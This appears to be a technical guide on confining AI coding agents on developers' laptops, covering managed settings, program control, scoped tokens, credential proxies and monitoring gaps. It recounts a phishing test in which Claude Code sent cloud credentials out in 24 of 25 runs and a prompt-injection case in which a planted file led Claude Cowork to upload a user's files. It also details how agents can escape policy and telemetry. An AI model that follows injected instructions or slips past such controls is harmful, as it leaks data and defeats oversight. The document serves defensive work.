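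### Settings from a server and settings on the device

Some companies have no MDM, and others let people work on laptops it does not cover. Claude Code can fetch managed settings from Anthropic's servers at startup and hourly after that. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and says that on an unmanaged device a user can bypass it without administrator rights.

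The middle column summarises Anthropic's list of scenarios. The last column follows from Anthropic's description of settings delivered by MDM or a system file, and assumes the developer has no administrator rights.

| Situation | Server-delivered settings | Device-delivered settings |
|---|---|---|
| The developer edits the cached policy | The edited copy applies at start-up until the next successful fetch, and a few values last until a relaunch | The developer cannot edit the source |
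| The developer deletes the cached policy | Claude Code behaves as on a first launch, so a session may open before the policy arrives | The developer cannot delete the source |
| Anthropic's server is unreachable | The cached copy applies; without one, there are no server settings | They still apply |
| The developer signs in through another organisation | The company's settings do not arrive | They still apply, and can require a particular organisation |
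| The session uses another model provider | Claude Code does not fetch the settings | They still apply |
| Someone intercepts the network connection | The settings may arrive altered | Claude Code reads them from the laptop |
| The laptop has an old version of Claude Code | Versions from before this feature ignore the settings | A minimum-version rule can stop an old version from starting, if that version can read the rule |
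| The developer runs a modified Claude Code | The modified program need not apply them | The modified program need not apply them |

Device delivery is the better choice in nearly every case in the table, but it has gaps. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud do not read files on the laptop, so a company that uses them needs server settings as well. Claude Cowork sessions, by contrast, never fetch policy from the web console. If a company requires Cowork to run entirely inside its virtual machine, Claude Code can't read the laptop's policy either.

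A company that uses both sources can deal with the precedence problem described above by delivering the same policy through both or by telling Claude Code to merge them. OpenAI uses all three of Codex's sources internally, with the system-level ones as a consistent baseline, and requires employees to sign in to its own workspace.

A policy delivered from a server may not be in place when the first session starts. When a developer signs in at start-up, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the policy, then opens the session whether or not it has arrived. The "forceRemoteSettingsRefresh" setting makes Claude Code exit if the fetch fails. The developer's company can deliver this setting through MDM so that it applies before the first fetch. It doesn't affect sessions that never fetch server settings, such as those using another model provider.

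The June 2026 Codex documentation describes cloud requirements as a best-effort layer. Codex uses a signed local copy if it has a valid one. Otherwise it tries to fetch the requirements, and if that fails it continues without them. Since other parts of Codex's permission system changed over the summer, a company should check this behaviour in the version it installs.

Server delivery also gives whoever controls the web console power over every laptop, because a hook sent from the console is a command that runs under each developer's account. In interactive sessions, Claude Code therefore shows developers the hooks and certain other risky settings, asks for approval, and exits if they refuse. Automated runs cannot ask, so they apply the settings for that run without approval.

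Google describes its console controls as "immutable at the local level" and prefers them to system settings for enforcing policy. The console controls are harder to change than a file on a laptop where the developer is an administrator. But Anthropic's last scenario also applies to Gemini CLI. Its source code is public, and a modified copy need not apply the controls.

### Developers with administrator rights

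Developers often have administrator rights on their laptops because they install compilers, drivers and container software. With those rights, they can edit Claude Code's managed settings directly. MDM can redeploy the settings file or profile on a schedule, which limits how long a change lasts but does not prevent it.

The agent runs under the same account as such a developer but normally without root privileges, which the developer has to unlock with a password. It therefore can't change a policy file owned by root, as it could an ordinary settings file, unless the laptop grants root privileges without a password.

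Some Windows locations that appear to hold managed policy offer little protection. Changing machine-wide policy in the registry requires administrator rights, but changing the current user's policy does not, and Anthropic advises treating settings there as "a convenience default". Codex keeps its managed defaults on Windows in the user's home directory, although its requirements file is in a system location.

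In the Windows Subsystem for Linux, Claude Code normally reads policy only from a Linux directory that the developer can change, even without Windows administrator rights. An administrator can make Claude Code inherit the Windows policy with a setting in one of the protected Windows sources. Cortex Code also uses a Linux system directory there, so companies should check who can write to it.

A policy of this kind has no effect on an agent that does not read it. Anthropic states that its managed settings apply only to Claude Code, and many developers use more than one AI tool. A company can write a policy for each product it knows about, and Jamf's service generates such policies from a common set of choices, but an agent that nobody has configured needs a different kind of control.

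### Control over which programs may run

An operating system can check a program when it starts, whichever shell, editor or service started it. On macOS, Apple's Endpoint Security framework lets an approved security tool take part in that decision:

1. A process asks the kernel to execute a program file.
2. The kernel holds the request and sends the security tool an event that includes the file's path, its code signature and the process that made the request.
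3. The tool compares these details with its rules and answers "allow" or "deny".
4. The kernel starts the program or returns an error.

Santa is an open-source tool that controls which programs can run. Google created it, and North Pole Security now maintains it. In monitor mode, Santa blocks only programs that a rule forbids, while in lockdown mode it blocks any program that no rule allows. Companies usually deliver its configuration through MDM.

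Microsoft's App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control, is part of Windows and checks libraries and drivers as well as programs. If a company signs its policy, Windows accepts only a replacement signed with an authorised key, which makes the policy much harder for a local administrator to remove than an ordinary settings file. App Control does not check Linux programs inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

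Both systems need a way to recognise a program. A path rule identifies it by location, a hash by its exact contents, and a signature by the developer who published it. SELinux, a security system in the Linux kernel, uses a label stored with the file.

| Identification | What it still covers | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Path | An updated version in the same place | A copy elsewhere; it also matches any other program put in that place |
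| Hash | The same file in any directory | Every new version, because any change to the file changes the hash |
| Signature | New versions and copies from the same publisher | Unsigned builds and builds that someone else has signed; a publisher-wide rule also covers the publisher's other products |
| SELinux label | The labelled file, whether a process uses its name, full path or a link | A copy that takes its label from another directory; an update can also lose the label |

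Path rules are safe only for locations that ordinary users cannot write to, so by default App Control ignores a path rule if anyone other than an administrator can write to the location. Commercial agents update often, so signature rules are usually the most practical for them.

A blocklist misses any agent the company has not heard of. An allowlist would stop those agents, but it would also block developers' own builds, because every build produces a new, unsigned program. Santa can automatically allow files that an approved compiler creates, so those builds run, but so does any agent compiled from source with that compiler.

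Interpreters are a larger gap. Gemini CLI is a JavaScript program that runs in Node, so the operating system checks Node rather than Gemini CLI. JavaScript developers need Node, and once the company allows it, they can use it to run any other agent written in JavaScript. Python creates the same problem. By design, Santa does not check scripts, because they are too numerous and change too often to list. App Control restricts scripts in PowerShell and some other Microsoft script hosts, but not in interpreters like Node and Python, which do not check scripts against its policy. An agent can also run as an extension inside an editor's existing process, so it might not start a new program.

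A simple list of allowed programs can't require Copilot to run only inside Nav's sandbox. Blocking the ordinary Copilot program also prevents the sandbox from starting it, while allowing the program also permits launches without the sandbox. A custom tool could take into account which process requested the launch, since Apple's event identifies it.

### Confinement at program start with SELinux

SELinux can combine the two decisions. It assigns each file a type and each process a domain, which determines what the process may do. An administrator could give an agent's program file its own type and write a rule that any process started from that file enters an agent domain. The policy must also allow the process that launches the agent to execute the file, the file to serve as an entry point to the agent domain, and the launching process to move into that domain.

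The kernel then applies the agent domain whether an editor or script starts the agent by its full path or a developer types the command in a terminal. Processes the agent starts stay in the domain unless another rule moves them. This closes the gap in Nav's alias on Linux, because the company no longer has to find and wrap every way of launching the agent.

The restrictions still apply only if the agent starts from the labelled file. A second copy in the developer's home directory normally gets the label for home files and starts without the restrictions. With an interpreted agent, the transition can take place if a process executes the labelled script directly. If the process instead starts Node and passes the script as an argument, the transition depends on Node's label.

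The larger obstacle is that the company has to write the agent's SELinux domain itself and keep it working with compilers, package managers and test tools, because Linux distributions that enable SELinux usually leave ordinary user sessions unconfined. A developer with root access can also change labels or turn enforcement off. macOS has no documented way for an administrator to attach a Seatbelt profile to another company's program whenever it starts. SELinux is a good model for enforcing confinement at launch, but it doesn't help the many developers who work on Macs.

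### Why employees work around security rules

Developers are more likely to look for gaps like these when the rules interfere with their work. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. Earlier research had mostly asked whether people complied, but this paper found that employees who cared about security and felt unable to follow the official rule devised their own substitute, which they believed gave reasonable protection and let them finish their work.

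The researchers called this shadow security because security staff and senior managers usually could not see it. The substitutes might be weaker than the official rule, but they showed where the rule did not fit the job. Kirlappos and colleagues advised companies to learn from these substitutes when designing controls, not just stamp them out. A developer who turns off the sandbox for one failing build and then turns it back on is doing much the same thing.

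Older studies help explain when people reach that point. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, combined 139 questionnaire responses about passwords with 30 interviews. They found that people circumvented password rules that did not fit their working practices, often without understanding the threats behind them. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two companies and proposed that people have a limited willingness to bear the burden of security for their employer. Each demand uses up some of that willingness, and people comply less once it runs out.

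These studies predate coding agents, and interviews are better at showing why people do something than how often they do it, so the studies can't be used to predict what share of developers would bypass a sandbox. Their explanation does fit the evidence from agents, including the broad allow rules that many Claude Code users have saved and the long list of builds that need exceptions. It suggests that a company should treat failed builds and repeated prompts as security risks, even when each restriction is justified.

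A stricter MDM policy may leave a laptop less confined. If the policy makes Claude Code exit whenever its sandbox is unavailable, a developer with a deadline may switch to another agent for which the company has no policy. Installing the sandbox's dependencies before requiring the sandbox reduces that risk, and so does giving developers a quick, visible way to request an exception.

### Making the sandbox the default

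Nav relied more on making its sandbox, cplt, easy to use than on prohibiting agents from running without it. cplt comes in the same package as the agents, so most of Nav's developers don't have to choose a sandbox, install it or remember a different command. Running an agent without cplt takes extra effort, whereas usually it is adding a sandbox that does.

Nav says that none of its protection depends on a developer choosing to run it, but a separately installed agent is an exception. Nav publishes no count of sessions started inside and outside the sandbox, so the size of this gap is unknown. It says it has not caught an agent deleting a repository, and it does not claim that the sandbox has reduced incidents. It argues instead that prevention is a small burden compared with the irreversible actions an agent's credentials allow.

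Nav prefers to keep a project's rules in its repository rather than in MDM. Laptop administrators control the rules in MDM, and they may not know which secrets a particular repository uses, while its developers do. MDM is better suited to rules that should apply to every laptop, such as requiring the sandbox and setting the minimum version. The repository can then add its own restrictions, as long as it cannot relax the company's.

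A company could combine Nav's default with program control and block known agents that arrive by any other route. This would catch honest mistakes and make a deliberate bypass harder, though interpreters would still leave a gap. It would also remove the alternative that developers turn to when the supplied agent fails. Research on shadow security suggests that they would find another alternative unless the company fixed those failures quickly.

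## Limiting the credentials an agent can use

A well-confined agent on the developer's laptop can still merge its own pull request into the main branch, because the network request carries a valid token and goes to a host the sandbox allows. Nav concludes that a confined agent can do damage anywhere its token can reach.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an operating system built around agents, argues that rules on system calls in general cannot establish who authorised a program to use the valid credential it presents. The kernel cannot distinguish a push the developer requested from one caused by injected text. A company therefore also has to limit the credential and the actions the service will accept with it.

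### Branch protection

GitHub receives every request to change the repositories it hosts, whether the agent runs in a sandbox, in an editor extension or on an unmanaged machine. It can refuse the request in any of these cases, so it provides complete mediation for those repositories, which an alias or shim cannot.

Branch protection is the most useful example for coding agents. Suppose that a rule on the main branch accepts changes only through a pull request that a second person has approved. An editor starts an agent outside the sandbox, and the agent fixes a bug and tries to push the fix straight to main:

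1. Git sends the new commits to the server with the developer's token.
2. The server identifies the account from the token and confirms that it may write to the repository.
3. The server checks the rule for main. The commits did not come through an approved pull request, so it rejects the push and main stays as it was.
4. The agent can push the same commits to a new branch and open a pull request, which then waits for a reviewer.

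cplt's git guard would have blocked the command on the laptop if the command had passed through it. Nav values this because the warning comes earlier.

The rule covers only changes to the branches it names, so an agent can still delete the repository, publish a release or copy private code if its token permits those actions. Depending on the settings, an agent with an administrator's token may also be exempt from the rule or able to remove it. The server identifies only the account, so an agent with the developer's token could approve a colleague's pull request, and the approval would count as the developer's review.

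### Scope and lifetime

A token's scope is the set of resources and operations it permits, and its lifetime is how long the service accepts it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends limiting both. Credentials should cover only the exact resources and operations a job needs, and should expire when the job is complete.

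A token that works on 40 repositories for 90 days exposes 40 × 90 × 24 = 86,400 repository-hours, while a one-hour token for one repository exposes one repository-hour. The table also shows the exposure when only the number of repositories or only the token's lifetime changes.

| Lifetime | 40 repositories | One repository |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 86,400 repository-hours | 2,160 repository-hours |
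| One hour | 40 repository-hours | 1 repository-hour |

In this calculation, a shorter lifetime reduces exposure 2,160-fold and a narrower scope reduces it 40-fold, but these figures don't measure relative importance because they leave out how much harm a thief can do in an hour. A script can copy or delete a repository in minutes, so if a thief acts at once, a one-hour token for 40 repositories may be almost as damaging as the 90-day one, and only a narrower scope would have helped. A short lifetime helps most when somebody finds the token later, for example in an old log or backup.

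The sum also counts permission to read a repository the same as permission to delete it, and a test project the same as the company's payment system. It doesn't account for renewal either. A developer who uses one-hour tokens for eight hours a day over 60 working days exposes 480 repository-hours in total, although a thief who copies one token gets at most one repository-hour. If the laptop also holds a login that can be used to obtain new tokens, an unconfined agent may be able to use it to keep access for as long as the login lasts.

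Choosing a narrow scope in advance is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program. An agent repairing a failing test may find the fault in a library in another repository. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. One workable answer is to start with a narrow token and issue another when the task needs it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions.

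The same guidance warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a component of a customer-support system, and the agent keeps using stored permissions for actions that should each have required a new check. On the laptop, the equivalent would be a session that keeps its access to a repository after the developer leaves the project.

### A separate identity for the agent

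If the agent uses the developer's token, GitHub attributes the agent's actions to the developer and gives the agent the developer's permissions. A separate identity lets the company set narrower permissions for the agent and revoke them without locking the developer out. It also lets the service's audit logs show which of the two acted.

OneCLI, a gateway that supplies credentials to agents, can connect to GitHub in two ways. If a user connects it through OAuth, a standard way of granting an application access to an account, it can reach every repository the user can. If a company connects it as a GitHub App, which has its own identity, it can reach only the repositories selected for it. OneCLI recommends the GitHub App for teams.

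The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that every agent have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys. It also tells organisations to keep a register of agents and refuse access to any agent or key that is not on it. A company that did this for its code host could refuse an unregistered agent, however it was started. But an agent that used the developer's token instead of its own key would look like the developer, so the code host would not refuse it.

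A separate identity also doesn't prevent the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a more powerful program to act for them. The guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent made them. A stranger who can open an issue in a repository but not change its code can misuse a coding agent in the same way. If the agent follows instructions hidden in the issue and has permission to write to the repository, it makes the change for the stranger. Narrow permissions limit this damage whether the agent acts under its own identity or the developer's.

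There is no consensus on whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user. Anthropic expects the answer may be a blend of the two. Claude Cowork already works somewhat like this. Its virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions for that session instead of the user's credentials, and Anthropic says this token can be revoked independently of the user's own.

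NIST is working on standards for limiting agents' credentials but has not finished a design. In a draft, Booth and colleagues propose testing how existing standards apply to agents, including OAuth for granting permissions and SPIFFE for giving running programs cryptographic identities. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people while linking each agent to the user who delegated the work. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses.

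NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has announced a summary of those comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI.) The centre has yet to draft a project description, and the practical guide that the project is meant to produce would come after that. In a post about the comments, NIST adds that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. Companies therefore don't need to wait for the guide before replacing shared or permanent tokens.

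The NIST draft's software development example concerns automated deployment pipelines, and the agencies' guidance covers organisations' agent systems in general. Neither is mainly about agents on laptops. The guidance advises using agent systems only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out giving a coding agent credentials for a production database.

### Removing tokens from the agent's environment

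Developers often keep tokens in environment variables, so a token set for one deployment script can reach the agent, the test runner and any library the tests load.

According to Nav, cplt's filter on these variables blocks the names used by Amazon and Microsoft cloud tools, along with those for database addresses and package-registry tokens. It allows some groups of variables based on how their names start, unless the ending suggests a secret, so COPILOT_DEBUG reaches the agent but COPILOT_API_KEY does not. Because the filter works by name, it can miss a secret stored in a variable with a harmless-looking name. Nav's own list of approved variables includes one, used by monitoring tools, that may contain a login.

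The GitHub token is harder to remove because the agent needs it. cplt passes on any of the usual environment variables for the token that the developer has set. On macOS, the agent can also use the system keychain, where Copilot stores its token. cplt's environment filter therefore protects a developer's cloud account much better than it protects the GitHub account Nav is worried about.

When the guard on gh is active, cplt passes the GitHub token in a one-time file instead of an environment variable. In a typical handover like this, a launcher writes the token to a private file, the intended program reads it once, and the file disappears. Programs that the agent starts later do not inherit the token, so it is harder to copy. The token's permissions stay the same, so the agent can still use gh to do anything the token allows, such as closing an issue or changing a setting, unless the guard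 blocks the command.

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, instructions for a framework whose agents handle reports of unpublished vulnerabilities, also uses a wrapper to start Claude Code in a clean environment. An optional alias runs the wrapper when the developer types "claude". The clean environment is a guardrail with the same gaps as any alias, because a session started without the wrapper may inherit the developer's tokens.

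### Proxies that add the credential

A credential proxy lets an agent use a token without ever receiving it. nono, a sandbox that Nav compares with its own, includes one. A request to GitHub goes through these steps:

1. The agent's program sends the request to an address on the laptop where the proxy is listening. The request does not contain the real token.
2. The proxy identifies the service from the address and checks any rules for it.
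3. The proxy adds the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
4. GitHub carries out the request, and the proxy returns the reply.

If an injected instruction tells the agent to send its GitHub token to a stranger, the agent has nothing useful to send. But it can still ask the proxy to merge a pull request. To prevent this, the proxy has to refuse the request or hold a token that does not allow merging. nono permits every kind of request to a service unless the configuration limits requests to particular operations and paths.

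Nav describes nono as limiting the token so that GitHub itself refuses disallowed requests. That is true only if the token has a narrow scope. If a proxy rule blocks the request instead, GitHub never receives it and would have accepted it from any program that held the token directly.

Other products give the agent a placeholder instead of the real credential. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the host that intercepts requests from the sandbox and replaces the placeholder with the real credential. OneCLI checks a request against its rules before adding a credential, and can require a person to approve an action such as deleting a branch.

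These products hide the token's value but do not limit what the agent can do with it. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* explains that the proxy can obtain a credential from a command-line tool that the developer is already signed in to. If that login covers all 40 repositories, the agent can reach all 40 through the proxy. Stored credentials are also available by default to every sandbox the developer creates afterwards, so a developer who wants only one project's agent to use a token has to tie it to that project's sandbox.

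### Two data thefts at Anthropic

In the phishing exercise described earlier, Claude Code sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result shows that Claude Code complied consistently with that prompt, but it does not measure how often phishing succeeds in general. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

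If the credentials file had contained a one-hour token, the attacker would have had at most an hour to use it. A narrowly scoped token would have given access to only part of the cloud account. With a credential proxy and no credentials file, the agent would have had only a placeholder. The company could still have lost data the agent was allowed to fetch, but the attacker could not have kept using the account after the session ended.

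After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, where someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The company added a recognisable string to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An agent without cloud credentials could not have given any away, even if it had followed the instructions.

An outside researcher reported another case, in which the attacker used their own credentials instead of the user's. Claude Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to approved hosts, including api.anthropic.com, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it checked only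 the destination.

Giving the user narrower tokens would not have prevented this, because the attacker supplied the token. Anthropic fixed the problem by checking the credential as well as the host. A proxy inside the virtual machine now decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes on only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. It also blocks headers that could make the server fetch data from elsewhere.

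Anthropic put this proxy in the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from other API requests. But the check runs on the same system as the agent's code, so a program that took full control of that system might be able to interfere with the check.

Anthropic now treats putting a host on an allowlist as permission to use every function on that host. By the same reasoning, an agent on a developer's laptop that can reach github.com to push the company's code might also push that code to a stranger's repository, using a token the stranger supplied. Nav says cplt does not prevent misuse of allowed hosts. A proxy that replaces the token in each request with the company's own should stop this particular upload, because the stranger's repository would not normally accept changes from the company's account.

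### Credentials issued only in a confined environment

A company can make an unconfined launch less useful by issuing its sensitive credentials only to agents in a confined or remote environment.

Suppose the token for deploying to the test servers exists only in a remote environment that the company runs. An agent started from an editor extension on a developer's laptop can still edit files and run local tests, but the servers will reject its attempts to deploy because it has no token. To deploy, the developer has to start the agent in the remote environment, where the limits already apply. The company can therefore protect the test servers without finding every way to start an agent on the laptop.

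*Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes how to keep a GitHub token out of the remote sandbox where a Gemini agent runs. Inside the sandbox, gh has a dummy token that satisfies its login check. A proxy at the edge of the environment replaces the dummy with the real token in requests to GitHub. But the example uses a personal access token, which GitHub accepts from anywhere, so if the developer keeps a copy on a laptop, an unconfined agent there can use it too. The company should therefore create a separate token for the remote environment and keep it off laptops.

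Other systems attach the limits to the credential. Classmethod's *I tried to have NemoHermes read a private repository* describes OpenShell, which manages sandboxes for agents. When a user attaches a GitHub credential to a sandbox, OpenShell also limits which hosts the sandbox may contact with it and which programs may use it, so a developer cannot forget to set the network rules for that credential.

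Tying a credential to a sandbox is harder when the sandbox runs on the developer's laptop. The issuer needs evidence that the request comes from inside the sandbox. But confined and unconfined programs run under the same account, so an unconfined agent could present any password or key kept in the developer's files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. The proof would also have to show that the sandbox's limits are in place, because an unmodified copy of Claude Code can run without a sandbox.

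Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how this would be enforced, but leave both questions open in their draft. For now, a remote environment is the safer choice for the most sensitive credentials, because they never reach the laptop.

### What narrower credentials cost

If a token expires before the task finishes, the task stops partway unless something renews the token. A change that spans several repositories needs a token with a wider scope or several tokens. Developers also can no longer sign in once for all their tools.

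Magpie's setup stops sandboxed commands from reading most of the home directory, but it makes an exception for gh, which runs outside the sandbox because it needs the system keychain to sign in. Magpie requires approval for gh commands that change or delete things and blocks the ones that print the token. These rules check the command's text, so confinement no longer protects the token in gh commands run outside the sandbox. The exception also doesn't apply when the agent combines gh with most other commands or sends its output to a file, so gh then runs inside the sandbox and fails.

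Nav needed an exception in one of its own repositories. The policy file there includes a request to read a Google cloud credential, a type of file that cplt normally blocks. Once a developer accepts the request, the agent can read the credential itself, and only the credential's scope and lifetime limit what a thief could do with it.

A credential proxy has a different drawback, because the company has to trust it with all the tokens it holds. nono's proxy runs outside the sandbox. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, says its proxy runs on the same machine as the agent, so an operating-system sandbox has to keep the agent away from the proxy's files and the keychain, and make the proxy the agent's only route to the network. fnox's *Credential proxy* says that the agent receives placeholders, but that this does not stop other access by the same user. On our laptop, an agent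 that starts outside the sandbox could therefore read any real token that the developer's account can read, even if the proxy is working correctly.

A proxy must decrypt a request to add a token to it, unless programs send the proxy their requests unencrypted, as they do with nono. When the proxy decrypts traffic, programs that reject its certificate stop working. A mistake in the proxy's rules can also expose every service it handles. Anthropic's experience with Cowork is a reason to prefer an established proxy to one written in-house.

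The developer's own broad tokens are the hardest to limit. Developers need to push code, read logs and sometimes repair production systems, and their logins are often on the laptop. If a company gives the sandboxed agent a one-hour token but leaves a 90-day token for 40 repositories in the developer's home directory, an agent running outside the sandbox can still use the 90-day token, which provides 86,400 repository-hours of access.

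A company can also shorten the lifetime of these tokens, move administrator rights to accounts that developers use only when necessary, or require a physical security key. Magpie's setup requires someone to touch such a key for each signed commit, which an agent cannot do. It does not require a touch for SSH logins, including those Git uses to push code, so an agent with access to the key can push without anyone touching it. Requiring a touch for SSH logins too would prevent this, but it would interrupt the developer at every push and could bring back approval fatigue.

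## What monitoring has to record

A company that has narrowed the scope of its tokens still needs to find out when an agent runs unconfined. A launcher's log omits agents started without the launcher, so the company has to compare it with other records. It also has to know who could switch those records off, deliberately or by accident.

| Gap | Record that would show it | Who could suppress the record |
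|---|---|---|
| An agent starts without the launcher | An operating-system record of the process starting, compared with the launcher's log | Someone with administrator rights on the laptop |
| Another vendor's agent or a second copy runs | The same kind of record, with the program's path, arguments and signature; a connection to a model provider | Someone with administrator rights; the connection record is also missing on networks the company does not log |
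| Managed settings are missing or altered | The agent's report of the settings it loaded; the MDM system's own inventory | For the report, anyone who can turn off the agent's telemetry; for the inventory, an MDM administrator |
| A command runs outside the sandbox | The agent's record of the tool call; an operating-system record of the command | For the agent's record, the developer or a project's settings, unless managed settings prevent it |
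| Data leaves the laptop | A proxy or firewall log | Whoever administers the proxy or firewall |
| An agent uses a token at a service | The service's audit log | The service's administrators, including an agent that holds an administrator's token |

These records come from the agent itself, the operating system, the network and the services that accept the tokens.

### The agent's own telemetry

Claude Code can export measurements and event records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. A company receives this data only after it turns on the export and names a collector, the server that receives it.

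The events cover much of what a security team would want to know. For each permission decision, Claude Code records the tool, the outcome, and whether the decision came from the user, a hook or the configuration. Recent versions also record the permission mode and the auto mode classifier's verdict. If the developer signed in with a Claude account, the event includes their email address. If the company reaches the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the event identifies only the installation and the session, and the company has to add the developer's name itself.

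Since version 2.1.274, Claude Code has also reported which administrator sources supplied its managed settings, at start-up and again if they change. This would expose the accident described earlier, in which a setting in the web console displaces an MDM profile. An extra option adds a hash of the combined policy to the event, so an administrator can find the laptops whose policy differs from the rest.

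To see which commands leave the sandbox, a company has to turn on logging of tool details. The record of each shell command then includes its full text and a field showing whether Claude asked to run it unsandboxed. A setting lets commands on the exclusion list leave the sandbox without Claude asking, so a company should test whether the field marks them too.

Managed settings protect this stream only in part. If they name the collector, Claude Code discards any conflicting destination that a developer has set. But a separate setting controls whether each type of record is exported, and a developer's own configuration or a project's settings file can turn that export off. Administrators need to set both the destination and the exporter in managed settings. They also need version 2.1.217 or later, because in earlier versions a developer's setting could redirect one type of record to another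 collector.

An update can also remove a record. Claude Code used to send a safety event that included the number of connections the sandbox's proxy had refused. Versions from 2.1.312 onward do not send it, and no setting restores it. A dashboard built on that event would show refusals falling to zero, which a security team could mistake for an improvement.

However it is configured, this telemetry covers only the sessions that the agent's program reports. If one developer's records stop, the developer may be on holiday, may have switched to another agent, or may be using a laptop that has lost its managed settings. The last case is the most worrying because companies usually turn on telemetry through those same settings, so a laptop that stops enforcing the sandbox usually stops reporting too. To notice this, the company needs an independent list to compare with the records, such as the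 MDM system's inventory of laptops with Claude Code installed.

Like a check on command text, telemetry can record that the agent ran "npm test" but not which files the tests opened.

### Process events from the operating system

Apple's Endpoint Security framework, which lets a security tool on macOS approve or deny a program, can also report each process execution. According to Apple, the report gives access to the new program's arguments, environment variables and open files. Objective-See, which publishes Mac security tools, used the framework to build a monitor that captures each process's path, arguments and code signature. A sensor with that information could spot a second copy of Claude Code in a home directory, because the signature would be Anthropic's but the path would differ from that of the company-managed copy.

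On Linux, sensors can get similar events from the kernel's audit system or from eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Windows can log the creation of each process. Elastic, a security software company, describes the filter drivers that developers write to observe file activity on Windows.

A detection rule has to match the way the launcher works. Claude Code takes over its corporate launcher's process, so sessions started with and without the launcher may have the same parent, such as the developer's shell. A rule that expects the launcher to be the parent would raise an alarm for every correct session. The sensor has to check whether the same process ran the launcher just before it ran the agent. On Linux, Nav's cplt creates a new process for Copilot, so checking the parent should work there.

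Process names are also unreliable. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs behind a launcher, its background helpers appear in process monitors under the program file's versioned name instead of their usual labels. A monitoring rule should therefore match the file's path. Gemini CLI runs in Node, so only the process's arguments identify the agent.

Process events are the best source for finding missed launches because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. However, they contain little information about purpose. For example, a sensor can record that Git ran but not whether the developer had asked for a push. Someone with administrator rights may be able to stop the sensor, though its management console would normally show that the laptop had stopped reporting.

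The events can also contain secrets, because a company that stores environment variables in full also copies any tokens in them into another database.

### Gateway, network and service logs

A model gateway is a server that passes requests from agents to the model provider. Anthropic offers one that companies host themselves, and it logs each request with the user's identity from the company's sign-in system. The log is stored off the laptop, so the developer and the agent normally can't edit it. The log includes sessions started without the launcher, as long as they use the gateway.

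Network logs cover some of the traffic that goes elsewhere. If a laptop connects to a model provider the company does not use, somebody may be running an unapproved agent or may only have opened the provider's chat page in a browser. Process events from the same minute can usually show which. Destination logs are weaker evidence of data theft. In the Claude Cowork case described earlier, they would have shown a connection to Anthropic's own API, which the product makes routinely.

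Audit logs at code hosts and cloud services record what somebody did with a token, whichever program sent the request. Among these sources, only audit logs cover an agent on a computer the company does not manage. If the agent uses the developer's token, however, the log lists its actions under the developer's name. Claude Code's telemetry can help distinguish the agent's commits from the developer's. When tool details are on, recent versions record the identifier of each commit the agent makes through the shell, which the company can look up at the code host. A commit at the code host with no match in the telemetry may be the developer's own work, or the work of an agent that sends no telemetry. A company should also check what each audit log leaves out, since a service may record every change but not every read.

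Even an extensive log from the model provider does not replace other logs. Anthropic's Compliance API lets Enterprise customers retrieve activity records, chats and files. *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* (emi, 2026) points out that the API does not record every tool run, local file access or command in Claude Code, and recommends combining it with OpenTelemetry and with device and network logs.

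### Sensors and virtual machines

A sensor on the laptop's main operating system may not detect what happens inside a virtual machine. Vendors have documented this problem for two environments where agents run.

One gap in monitoring is WSL 2, the version of the Windows Subsystem for Linux that Anthropic recommends for sandboxing on Windows. Truesec's *Closing the Visibility Gap with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes it as a lightweight virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, file system and network stack. Anthropic warns that Windows sensors do not detect the processes running inside it. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that the subsystem had become "a blind spot for security teams" when it announced a plug-in for Defender for Endpoint.

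The plug-in puts a sensor inside the virtual machine and reports file, process and network events from there. Microsoft lists several limits:

- A WSL 2 instance can take up to 30 minutes to register. If a developer opens one for a 20-minute agent session and then closes it, it may never appear in the security portal.
- The plug-in does not support laptops with ARM64 processors.
- It does not guarantee visibility if the developer runs a custom Linux kernel. Microsoft recommends blocking custom kernels through device management.
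- It reports events but does not provide antimalware protection or let the security team send response commands to the Linux side.

Claude Code sends the same telemetry from WSL as from an ordinary session, which partly makes up for these limits. But if the company turns on telemetry through its Windows policy, it may have no record of what the agent does in Linux on a laptop where WSL neither inherits that policy nor has the plug-in.

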